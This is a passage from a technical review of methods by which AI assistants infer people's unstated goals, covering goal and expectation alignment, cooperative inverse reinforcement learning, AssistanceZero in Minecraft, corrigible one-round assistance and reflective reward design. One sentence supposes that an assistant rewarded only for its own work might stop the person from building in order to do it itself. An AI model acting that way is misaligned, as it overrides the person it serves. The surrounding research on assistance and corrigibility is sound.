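| The tea contains good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot has used the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder is by the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The first two facts explain the plan equally well, so we can't tell from the plan's length whether the person wants good leaves or wants the robot to use the ladder. Water gets the lowest score because it takes no extra steps, even though the person certainly cares about it. This does no harm, because the scores affect only the order of the questions. The robot tries to achieve every expected fact unless the person says it doesn't matter.

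The robot then estimates the value of asking about each fact:

$$V^Q(f) = p(f \in G^*)\,V(f \in G^*) + \big(1 - p(f \in G^*)\big)\,V(f \notin G^*)$$

V represents how certain the robot would be, after a yes or a no, about whether it can achieve the hidden goal. Calculating V exactly would require testing a huge number of combinations of facts, so Mechergui and Sreedharan approximate it using the set of expected facts that could prevent the robot from achieving the goal. Here, that set contains only "the robot has used the ladder". If the person says yes to a fact that the robot can't achieve, V is 1, because failure is then certain. Otherwise, V is the product of the probabilities of the facts in the set, except any the person has just ruled out.

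Suppose the ladder fact has a probability of 0.5. If the person says the robot must use the ladder, V is 1. If they say it needn't, no obstacles remain, and V is again 1 because a product of no numbers equals 1. So the question is worth 1. A question about the leaves is worth only 0.5, because the ladder would still be in doubt after either answer. The robot can get the good leaves anyway, so it has little reason to ask whether the person wants them.

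The robot asks its questions in order of value until it meets one of three conditions:

1. The person says yes to a fact that the robot can't achieve, so no plan exists.
2. The person has said yes to facts that the robot can't achieve together with the stated goal, so again no plan exists.
3. The robot finds a plan that achieves the stated goal, every fact the person has confirmed and every fact it has not yet asked about.

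In the worst case, the robot asks about every expected fact, so it always finds a suitable plan if there is one.

By these formulas, the robot should ask about the ladder first, and a "no" should be enough for it to start making tea. But Mechergui and Sreedharan report an average of 4.2 queries over ten runs, with a maximum of 8, and don't explain why one query was not enough. If the robot had eight facts to ask about, asking in random order would take an average of 4.5 queries to reach the ladder. The ranking may therefore have helped very little in this example.

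The third condition can also lead to pointless work. If the robot never asks where the ladder should be, its plan includes putting the ladder by the cupboard, because that is part of the state the person expected. The robot may do more work because the algorithm is designed to reduce the number of questions.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) assumed in its first version that the robot could achieve facts together if it could achieve each one separately. This fails if, for example, a one-handed robot has to hold both a cup and a kettle. The 2024 version drops this assumption, but its approximation of V still multiplies the facts' probabilities as if they were independent.

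### How hard the problem is

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that goal alignment is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and nobody knows how to solve all such problems quickly.

The proof shows that any method that solves every goal alignment problem could also solve every ordinary planning problem. It starts with an arbitrary planning problem and gives the robot that problem's actions, initial state and goal. The person believes in a magic action that has no preconditions and achieves the whole goal, and suggests it as their plan. This plan contains no information about how to reach the goal, so the robot has to solve the planning problem itself. The goal alignment problem therefore has a solution exactly when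 the planning problem does. Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution was already known to be PSPACE-hard, so goal alignment is also PSPACE-hard.

In this proof, the problem is hard only because planning is hard. It remains hard without reward functions or chance, but the proof doesn't show that a person's false beliefs make it harder than planning alone.

### Tests on planning problems

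Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 problems from the International Planning Competition, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They used each problem's original goal as the hidden goal and deleted one fact from it at random to create the stated goal. To create the person's false beliefs, they randomly deleted some of the actions' preconditions and some of the effects that make facts false. A program answered every query correctly. The researchers ran each problem ten times and compared the number of queries with the number of facts the robot could have asked about.

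| Type of problem | Facts the robot could ask about | Problems that needed no queries | Average queries in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 to 8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21 to 26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24 to 25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14.0 |
| Logistics | 12 to 13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8 to 10.8 |
| Rover | 42 to 69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot asked nothing because it could achieve everything the person expected. It satisfied the hidden goal without learning what that goal was. In Blocksworld, it asked about roughly 90% of the facts, so the ranking saved very few questions.

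Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the method saves more when there are more facts, but whether the robot can reach the expected state seems to matter more. Two Logistics problems with 13 facts needed no queries, while three with 12 needed about ten each. When the robot can't reach the expected state, it may ask too many questions for a real person. Few people would answer 29 questions about a single task, and those who did might get some wrong. One mistaken "no" could make the robot drop a fact that the person cared about.

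The simulated people also made only one kind of mistake. Their models lacked preconditions and effects, so they believed that actions were easier or less damaging than they were. None of them underestimated the robot. Each also left out only one fact, whereas a real person might leave out many.

The most demanding assumption is that the robot knows exactly what the person believes about it. To simulate the plan with the ladder, the robot has to know that the person thinks it can climb. The robot also learns only about the current task. Learning that the person wants good leaves in this cup of tea gives it no reason to expect that they want good coffee.

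### When the person writes a reward function

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extended the idea to agents whose actions have uncertain results and whose instructions come as a reward function. They treat the reward function as the person's attempt to produce the behaviour they expect. The attempt can fail because the person is wrong about the agent or didn't foresee how it would pursue the reward.

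In the simplest example, an agent can press one of two switches, after which it can do nothing more. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed up the two switches, so they reward the agent for pressing the unsafe one, and it ends up in the unsafe state. To get the agent to the safe state, the supervisor would need a reward function that looks wrong to them.

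Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no reward function that works in both the person's model and the agent's. This is a problem for inverse reward design, a method that treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of the one they intended. The example depends on rewarding the agent for an action. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, the same reward function would work in both models. The proof therefore shows that the search for a single true reward function can fail, but not how often.

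The supervisor expects the agent to end up in the safe state, and this expectation makes sense in either model. The new method is therefore meant to recover the supervisor's expectations. In general, an expectation limits how often the agent should visit a set of states, but the algorithm handles only expectations that the agent must visit a set or must avoid it.

Suppose a person rewards a robot for reaching the kitchen and thinks that the hallway is the quickest route. The robot knows that a fallen shelf blocks the hallway, and that it can get to the kitchen only through the nursery or the garden. The method works as follows:

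1. The robot works out which policies are best according to the person's beliefs. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.
2. It lists the states that every one of these policies visits, which here include the hallway and the kitchen. Any state that the person requires must be on this list, or they would not have been satisfied with the reward function.
3. It lists the states that none of these policies visits, here the nursery and the garden. Any state that the person forbids must be on this list.
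4. Using its own model, it looks for a policy that visits everything on the first list and avoids everything on the second. If there isn't one, it finds the policy that breaks the fewest of these requirements, weighted by how much it breaks them.
5. It asks about a requirement that this policy breaks, such as "Do I need to avoid the garden?", updates the lists and tries again.

If the person doesn't mind whether the robot uses the hallway or crosses the garden, the robot can go through the garden without asking about the nursery. As in the tea example, what the person expects limits what they could want, and the robot asks only when it can't satisfy everything they might want.

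Mechergui and Sreedharan explain why the robot can't read the person's wishes directly from the reward function by treating high rewards as goals and low ones as things to avoid. People often reward intermediate steps as hints, and they may give no reward or penalty to a state they think is inevitable or impossible. For example, a person who believes the nursery door is locked has no reason to penalise entering the nursery.

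The researchers tested the method on five kinds of grid world, such as mazes and connected rooms, with small errors in the person's model. The average number of queries ranged from 1.4 to about 14 and was highest on a grid of 121 squares. The method took less than four minutes on average even on the largest grids, while an earlier method, minimax-regret querying, didn't solve any of the problems within 30 minutes.

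A version of inverse reward design was much faster but broke an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations, while the new method broke none. But the researchers had simplified inverse reward design by removing its probability calculations, and their version couldn't ask questions. The new method also received perfect answers to its questions and had an exact model of the person's beliefs, which together guarantee that it breaks no expectations. The comparison mainly shows that asking helps when the answers are reliable.

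The method also assumes that the person works out the best policies correctly. In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan relax this assumption with the noisy-rational model, which allows for the possibility that the person had a slightly worse policy in mind. A state is then a possible goal if at least one plausible policy visits it, and a possible place to avoid if at least one misses it. More states qualify as each, which would probably lead to more questions, but the researchers didn't test this version. They also acknowledge that both methods still require knowing the person's model in advance.

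### When the agent doesn't know what the person believes

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, replaced the single known model with a set of models the person might have. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. They would like to see both but don't say so, because they think every route includes them. An agent that sends the tourist by metro gets them to the museum, but they miss the river and the city centre.

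The river crossing is a bottleneck, a state the agent has to pass through on every route to the goal. Tulli and colleagues assume that any unstated subgoal is a bottleneck in the person's model. The agent finds the bottlenecks in every model the person might have and treats them all as possible subgoals. It doesn't need a plan from the person, but it can discover only subgoals that the person left out because they seemed inevitable.

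The agent then works out which of these bottlenecks it can visit on a single trip. If it can visit them all, it doesn't have to ask. Otherwise, it first asks about any that it can't reach at all. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order is optimal, because the agent can't be sure of success until it has an answer about each of them. It then chooses the remaining questions to keep the expected number as low as possible, treating yes and no as equally likely.

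In simulations on 16-square grids, this strategy needed 2.0 to 3.3 queries on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On 64-square grids, it reduced queries by about 72% in three of the four environments, but had little or no advantage in the fourth, which had few bottlenecks. The researchers ran only three trials for each configuration, and the strategy took more than five minutes to prepare on the larger grids. They have not yet tested it with people.

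The set of models still has to include one that matches the person's beliefs closely enough to reveal the right bottlenecks. Tulli and colleagues point out that the agent could in principle consider every possible model. But for almost any state, somebody could believe that the only route to the goal passes through it, so the agent would have to treat nearly every state as a possible subgoal. Its model of the person would then no longer help it choose what to ask.

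Language models may offer another way to guess what a person believes, but they need to use the information well. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave several open language models the same kind of problem as in *Goal Alignment*, including the robot's model, the person's model and the person's plan. None asked questions unless told to. Even the best results without questions were modest. Qwen3.5-27B identified the complete goal, with nothing added, in 52% of the Rovers problems but only 12% of the Satellite problems.

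The researchers then told the models to ask questions, which another language model answered using the true goal. Gemma-4-26B improved from 13% to 42% in Blocksworld, but Qwen fell from 52% to 37% in Rovers. Both models added unwanted facts to the goal more often after asking, perhaps because some answers were misleading. The answers often listed the goal outright, which made the task easier than it would be with a real person. *Goal Alignment*'s algorithm uses correct answers more reliably, because it removes a fact only after a "no" and never adds one that the person didn't expect.

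Sikes and Sreedharan also describe earlier work that changes the agent's surroundings so that its normal behaviour matches what the person expects. In the kitchen, this could mean moving the good tea to a lower shelf. The robot could also explain that it can't climb ladders, much as the scouts' explanations helped their commanders.

Stronger language models also benefit from being told to consider what the user believes. Ruan and colleagues created 390 cases in which a user's request rests on a false belief, and used a language model to score the solutions. When they told GPT-5.6-Sol to infer the user's beliefs and background before answering, its average score rose from 24 to 37. When they also gave it ten turns of earlier conversation, the score rose to 68, although the conversations also contained clues about the real problem.

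In another test, Ruan and colleagues gave models a description of the user's beliefs and background. Accurate descriptions generally improved the solutions, but descriptions taken from other users led to worse solutions, on average, than no description. An agent that guesses a person's beliefs badly may therefore do better to follow the request as stated.

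## Helping before the goal is known

The tea-making robot resolved its uncertainty before it started work. Many helpers can't wait that long and don't need to. For example, someone who sees a neighbour marking out the corners of a house can start digging the foundation without knowing how many windows the house will have. But *MindZero* (2026) points out that an assistant that works out the goal late has little left to help with, while one that commits early may help with the wrong goal and have to make up for the mistake when it revises its guess.

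An assistance game models this situation as a two-player game in which a person and an agent share one reward. Only the person knows what earns the reward, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, the method the reconnaissance robot used to infer a soldier's priorities, and saw two problems with it. A robot that adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act as they would if the robot weren't there, which can be a poor way to teach it. Someone making a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

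### One reward, two players

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the robot both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The person also sees θ, which determines what they want. The robot has only a starting belief about θ. After each step, both players receive the same reward, R, which depends on the state, both actions and θ. The best pair of policies maximises

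$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where a^H and a^R are the actions of the person and the robot, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The reward has no term for teaching or learning, but the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

Games in which two players cooperate with different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player may need to consider everything the other has seen. Here, the human knows θ and the robot doesn't, but they otherwise have the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the situation. They proved that at least one optimal pair of policies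 depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

### Why a person would teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

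Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. A person working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects people to act this way would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5, take the average of about 0.25 and make 90 staples. The person does better by making one of each:

| Person makes | Value of the person's items | Robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
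| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A person working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break the assumption that they are simply doing the task well.

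In simulations on grid maps, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert demonstrations. An expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the second-best area. The robot learned most when it assumed that the person was only moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed near-perfect behaviour, it expected the same path for many different rewards, so the person couldn't show it which was right.

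The best pair of policies assumes that the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly before they start, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) relies instead on what each expects of the other. The person is pedagogic, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot is pragmatic, interpreting each action as the choice of somebody who knows it is learning. The scouts' two-level update applied a similar idea to acceptances and rejections. In the 2017 paper, the person's choices follow the noisy-rational model, with rationality parameter β. An action's value is the reward that the pair can expect from then on, which depends on how the robot will interpret the action. That interpretation depends on how likely a person with each goal is to take the action, which in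 turn depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues handle this circularity by working backwards from the end of the task and finding, at each step, choices and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

In their cooking example, a person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps to make soup. A literal robot, which assumes that the person acts as if it already knew the recipe, sees the same pause and fails to work out what they want. With four possible recipes, the pairs made the right meal this often:

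| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot, person who doesn't teach | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

These people were simulated and behaved as their robot partners expected. The figures show what the pair can gain when the robot is right about the person, but not how often the robot would be right.

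Fisac and colleagues also note that several conventions can work equally well. If a person has a red button and a blue one, pressing blue could mean "bring the blue object" or, if both players expect it, "bring the red object". People tend to settle on the obvious meaning, though it has no mathematical advantage. The method is also still too slow for large problems, since solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems in the class introduced earlier.

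### A building assistant in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier ones had fewer than 20. A person and an assistant build a house together in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks placed so far and the person's actions. The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds either air or one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain 1 point for every correct placement or removal and lose 1 for every incorrect one.

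The researchers first tried PPO, a popular learning method that adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it receives, without planning ahead. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of its early placements were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on what the person did, so the assistant learned most clearly that building loses points. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

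Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows what each move does and what counts as winning. The building assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so its neural network has to predict both. From the history of the game, the network produces four outputs:

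| Output | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which of the assistant's actions look promising |
| Value | How much reward the pair will earn from here |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each position in the finished house |
| Human action | What the person is likely to do next |

The goal output is the assistant's belief. It treats each position separately, so it needs only about 11,000 probabilities to cover all those houses. But it can't represent how blocks go together, for example that a wall will be either all stone or all wood. The network has to adjust its prediction for the rest of the wall when the person places the first stone.

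Before each action, the assistant runs many simulations of what might happen:

1. It chooses one of its own actions, a, at history h by maximising

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

   where Q is the action's average result so far, π is the network's policy and N counts how often the search has tried each action. The constant c sets how much the search favours promising actions that it has rarely tried.
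2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out what the blocks would look like.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the person may want.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not simulated before, where the network estimates the remaining value. It then uses the result to update Q for every action along the way.

After the simulations, the assistant favours the actions it tried most often. During training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the real blueprint and the person's actions.

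### What staying uncertain does

The third step makes the assistant cautious when it is unsure. If a stone block has probability p of being correct, placing it is worth

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.4 probability that stone belongs at some position. Placing a block there would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant should do something else and watch. If the person then lays stone beside that position and the probability rises to 0.8, placing the block would gain 0.6 points on average. The assistant can therefore dig a foundation early, because that requires little knowledge of the house, and leave the decorations until it knows more.

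The same calculation lets the assistant learn from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and the person broke one of the extra blocks. The assistant then removed the others, although nobody had programmed a rule for corrections. A person is unlikely to break a block that belongs in the house, so the assistant treated the action as evidence that the wall should be lower and changed its belief about the neighbouring blocks too. An assistant that had committed to one blueprint would have had no reason to remove the other blocks.

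The search also scores the person's simulated action using the belief about the goal after that action, because the person knows the house and their action reveals information about it. It scores the assistant's own action using the belief before that action, because the assistant's choice adds no information about what the person wants.

The full network built about 25% of the house, while a version without memory made a slightly negative contribution. During training, Laidlaw and colleagues limited how sharply the network could revise its goal predictions, because it tended to overfit to the most recent training houses. Without this limit, the assistant's share fell to 18%.

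### Building the model of the person

Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models for simulating that person. Two learned to build by maximising the reward, and one of these approximates the noisy-rational model. Three imitated five people, using recordings of 18 sessions, half played alone and half with an experienced player helping. The last three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with search by looking for rewarding actions while favouring those a person would be likely to take.

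The table gives the best imitation model and the corresponding piKL model. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to people's real actions.

| Model | Prediction error for people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
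| Imitation with search (piKL) | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-only models built too quickly and predicted people badly. The imitation model predicted people's individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL model predicted people almost as well as the imitation model did, and it built at about the same speed as people.

The researchers also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. In this game, assistants trained with the reward-only models, which assume that people are noisily rational, did worst. Those trained with the piKL models, which start from a few hours of play and add search, generally did best.

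### How much it helped

Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, using the imitation model as the person. They then used the piKL model as the person and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One of these learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action, and acted when it was confident, much as autocomplete does. The other received further training on recordings of the experienced player helping.

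| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Autocomplete with expert examples | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
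| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and let the policy choose actions directly. Its advantage over PPO therefore came from what it had learned, not from extra computation during the game.

The comparison with expert examples is less conclusive because only nine sessions of expert help were available to learn from. The researchers also didn't test the full method used for many chatbots, in which people compare alternative responses. More than half of an assistant's actions in this game are usually movements, and it is hard to judge whether stepping left was more helpful than climbing.

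Sixteen people then tested the assistants. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, once alone and once each with the expert-example assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the expert-example assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it responded to corrections.

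This is stronger evidence than there is for most of the systems so far, since the assistant worked with people and houses it had never encountered. But the participants could see exactly what they were supposed to build. Somebody designing a house as they go might break a block because they have changed their mind, and the assistant can't represent that because its game assumes that the goal stays fixed.

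### When preferences change every round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person may want something different each round. Suppose that every day a person wants tea, coffee or water, and can signal only by putting out a cup or a glass. The assistant sees the signal, brings a drink and finds out how good the choice was. They have to develop a code, such as cup for tea and glass for water, without discussing it.

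Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure their joint success by assistance regret. This compares what the pair earned over T rounds with what they would have earned from the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t, \pi_A^t; \theta_t)$$

Here π_H is the person's rule for choosing signals, π_A is the assistant's rule for responding, and θ_t is what the person wants in round t. α is the fraction of the best possible total that the pair is trying to match. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

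Their main results concern α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The players agree on nothing beforehand | Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) |
| The players share a code for announcing new policies | Regret grows roughly as √T, the best possible rate |
| The players aim for more than 63% | No efficient algorithm can guarantee success, unless RP = NP |
| Preferences react to how the pair plays | Full regret (α = 1) can grow in proportion to T |

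Halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds at the first rate and four times as many at the second.

The 63% limit comes from the difficulty of choosing a good code. A person with k signals can call for only k different responses, and each response satisfies some preferences and not others. Choosing the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences is a problem called maximum coverage. Beating 63% in every case is NP-hard, so a fast randomised algorithm that did it could be used to solve a huge range of problems thought to have no such algorithm (this is what RP = NP means). The limit applies to the worst case, and a pair with a handful of signals may do much better.

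The guarantees also require a lot of the person, who has to remember everything they have wanted so far, run an algorithm that plans for both players, and follow their own half of the plan. They also have to change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. To reach the faster rate, they have to spell out each new plan as a sequence of actions that the assistant can decode. The assistant's job is simpler, since for the slower rate it needs to know only its possible actions, the person's signals and the rewards it receives. Real users are unlikely to follow such an algorithm, so the results mainly show what a pair could achieve if both did their parts as specified.

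The preferences may change in any order, but the sequence has to be fixed before the game starts. Otherwise, an opponent could choose each preference in response to the players and exploit the fact that they choose their policies separately. In the drinks example, there is a drink each day that the assistant will get right with a probability of at most 0.5, and the opponent could make the person want that drink. A fixed code chosen in hindsight would have been right on at least two-thirds of the days, so the pair scores at least a sixth of a point less per round than that code. With five drinks and four signals, the same argument rules out even the 63% guarantee.

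Nobody's tastes work against them this systematically. Still, the guarantees don't cover a person who goes off tea because the assistant keeps bringing it.

### Resolving the goal in one round

Solving assistance games takes a lot of computation, so AssistanceZero approximates the solution and isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) instead found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly.

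In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have already stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the person. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side.

A literal robot expects somebody who wants the wide shape to do this every time, and somebody who wants the tall one to do it half the time. If its probability for the wide shape was b, it becomes

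$$b' = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b was 0.2, b′ is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. The person could have started on top, but then the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape. Whenever b starts below one-third, the person can't get the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, because the person can't correct its mistaken belief in time.

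Their solution adds one round of reasoning. The robot imagines a person who knows how the literal robot would respond, including its occasional mistakes, and who chooses the better action. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1. With b at 0.2 and the literal robot's reliability set to 1, the person can expect the following totals:

| Person wants | Person's block at the side | Person's block on top |
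|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the wide shape should start at the side, and a person who wants the tall one should start on top, because the robot is then less likely to misunderstand. A pragmatic robot that expects this can treat a block at the side as a clear request for the wide shape, whatever it believed before, and add its own block there.

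Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if the game meets two conditions. No two goals can share a best action for the person to take, and using these actions as signals must not make the outcome worse. Solution time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The algorithm also checks whether the conditions hold.

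Many games don't meet these conditions. In the office-supplies game, the person had to give up 0.02 to teach the robot. The Minecraft game has just over 20,000 actions and more than 10^400 goals, so most goals can't have their own action. Actions commonly narrow down the goal without settling it, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave this case for future work.

### When the model of the person is wrong

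Every method here relies on a model of how the person acts. Milli and Dragan warn that learning objectives from people may replace the problem of specifying the objective with the equally hard or harder problem of specifying the person.

The block-building example shows what is at stake. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape, the robot knows this, and everyone acts without mistakes. The pairs would then build the right shape this often:

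| | People who act as if alone | People who teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot fails when somebody who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side, because it then assigns probability 1 to the wide one. In this example, pragmatic reasoning helps only if more than half of people teach the robot.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. This is true in that a person who learns how the robot works can always get the shape they want, while the literal robot sometimes makes that impossible. But the paper tests its method only on simulated blocks, so it doesn't show how quickly real people would learn to signal this way.

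Milli and Dragan prove that giving a robot a model that predicts people better can make its inferences about their goals worse. In their example, people with one goal took an ambiguous action once, and people with another goal took it twice. The model that better predicted behaviour overall gave the action the same probability under both goals, so a robot using it would learn nothing about a person's goal from seeing the action. A less accurate model overestimated how often people with the second goal took the action, but it happened to make that goal twice as likely as the first, which was correct.

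Laidlaw and colleagues considered more than predictive accuracy when choosing their model, and they tested the assistant with 16 real people.

For language-model assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting another language model to play the person, possibly after training it on real conversations. That training appears to matter. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, and 283 participants compared the results. The copy trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages beat the original assistant in 58% of comparisons, while the copy trained with a prompted role-player beat it in 51%, no better than chance. On a separate benchmark of real users' requests, larger role-playing models brought no further improvement.

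## Learning what a person means by a value

The people who tested the Minecraft assistant could see the finished house before they placed a block. Someone who tells an agent to behave respectfully has no such picture of the result. They know that respect matters to them, but they may never have considered whether a farm robot that tidies a neighbour's field without asking is being helpful or rude. One influential view in psychology is that people in this position construct an answer when asked, rather than recalling one they already hold.

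Kanwal and Tran (2026) review the evidence for this view in *Constructive Alignment*. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear the odds of surviving than the odds of dying, even though both describe the same risk. Their apparent preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them.

The systems described so far treat a person's answer as evidence about something fixed, such as a set of weights or a blueprint. If people partly form their answer during the exchange, an agent can also help them think. Blair, Larson and Law built a system on this idea, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, which they describe in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They described an earlier version in a preprint, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024).

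### One person's definition of respect

In the main example, four agents share a grid of 36 squares, divided into four orchards of nine squares, and each agent owns one orchard. The blue agent earns points for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. Two of the three grey agents stand still, and the third moves around. The user watches the blue agent and says whether it acts respectfully.

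One participant judged respect only by whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. Blair and colleagues don't print this person's conversation, so the walkthrough below uses made-up clips, comments and probabilities that fit that definition. The suggestions in step 3 come from the researchers' example.

1. The system chooses varied trajectories. It starts with more than 1,000, which can come from agents moving at random, and turns each into numbers that give the positions of agents, apples and garbage at every step. A standard method called k-means clustering sorts them into k groups with similar numbers. The system takes the trajectory nearest the average of each group:

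$$\tau_i = \arg\min_{\tau \in C_i} \lVert \phi(\tau) - \mu_i \rVert$$

Here C_i is a group, φ(τ) is the numerical description of a trajectory and μ_i is the average of φ(τ) over the group.
2. The participant watches these trajectories as short clips and comments on each in one to three sentences. They call the blue agent respectful when it eats apples in its own orchard, and disrespectful when it leaves to pick up garbage in another one.
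3. A language model reads the comments with a text version of each clip. It suggests that the participant cares about whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and asks whether they also want to consider if it helps with garbage or steals apples. This participant says neither matters. A participant who changes their mind can go back to step 2 and comment on the clips again.
4. The language model judges trajectories from a second pool, and the system asks the participant about the one with the least certain judgment. In one, the agent steps over the boundary and straight back. The participant says that even one step is disrespectful.
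5. The system adds this comment to the language model's instructions and repeats step 4 until the model's judgment of every trajectory in the pool is certain enough.

The system measures uncertainty by comparing the probabilities that the language model gives to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful":

$$U(\tau) = 1 - \lvert p(\text{respectful}) - p(\text{disrespectful}) \rvert$$
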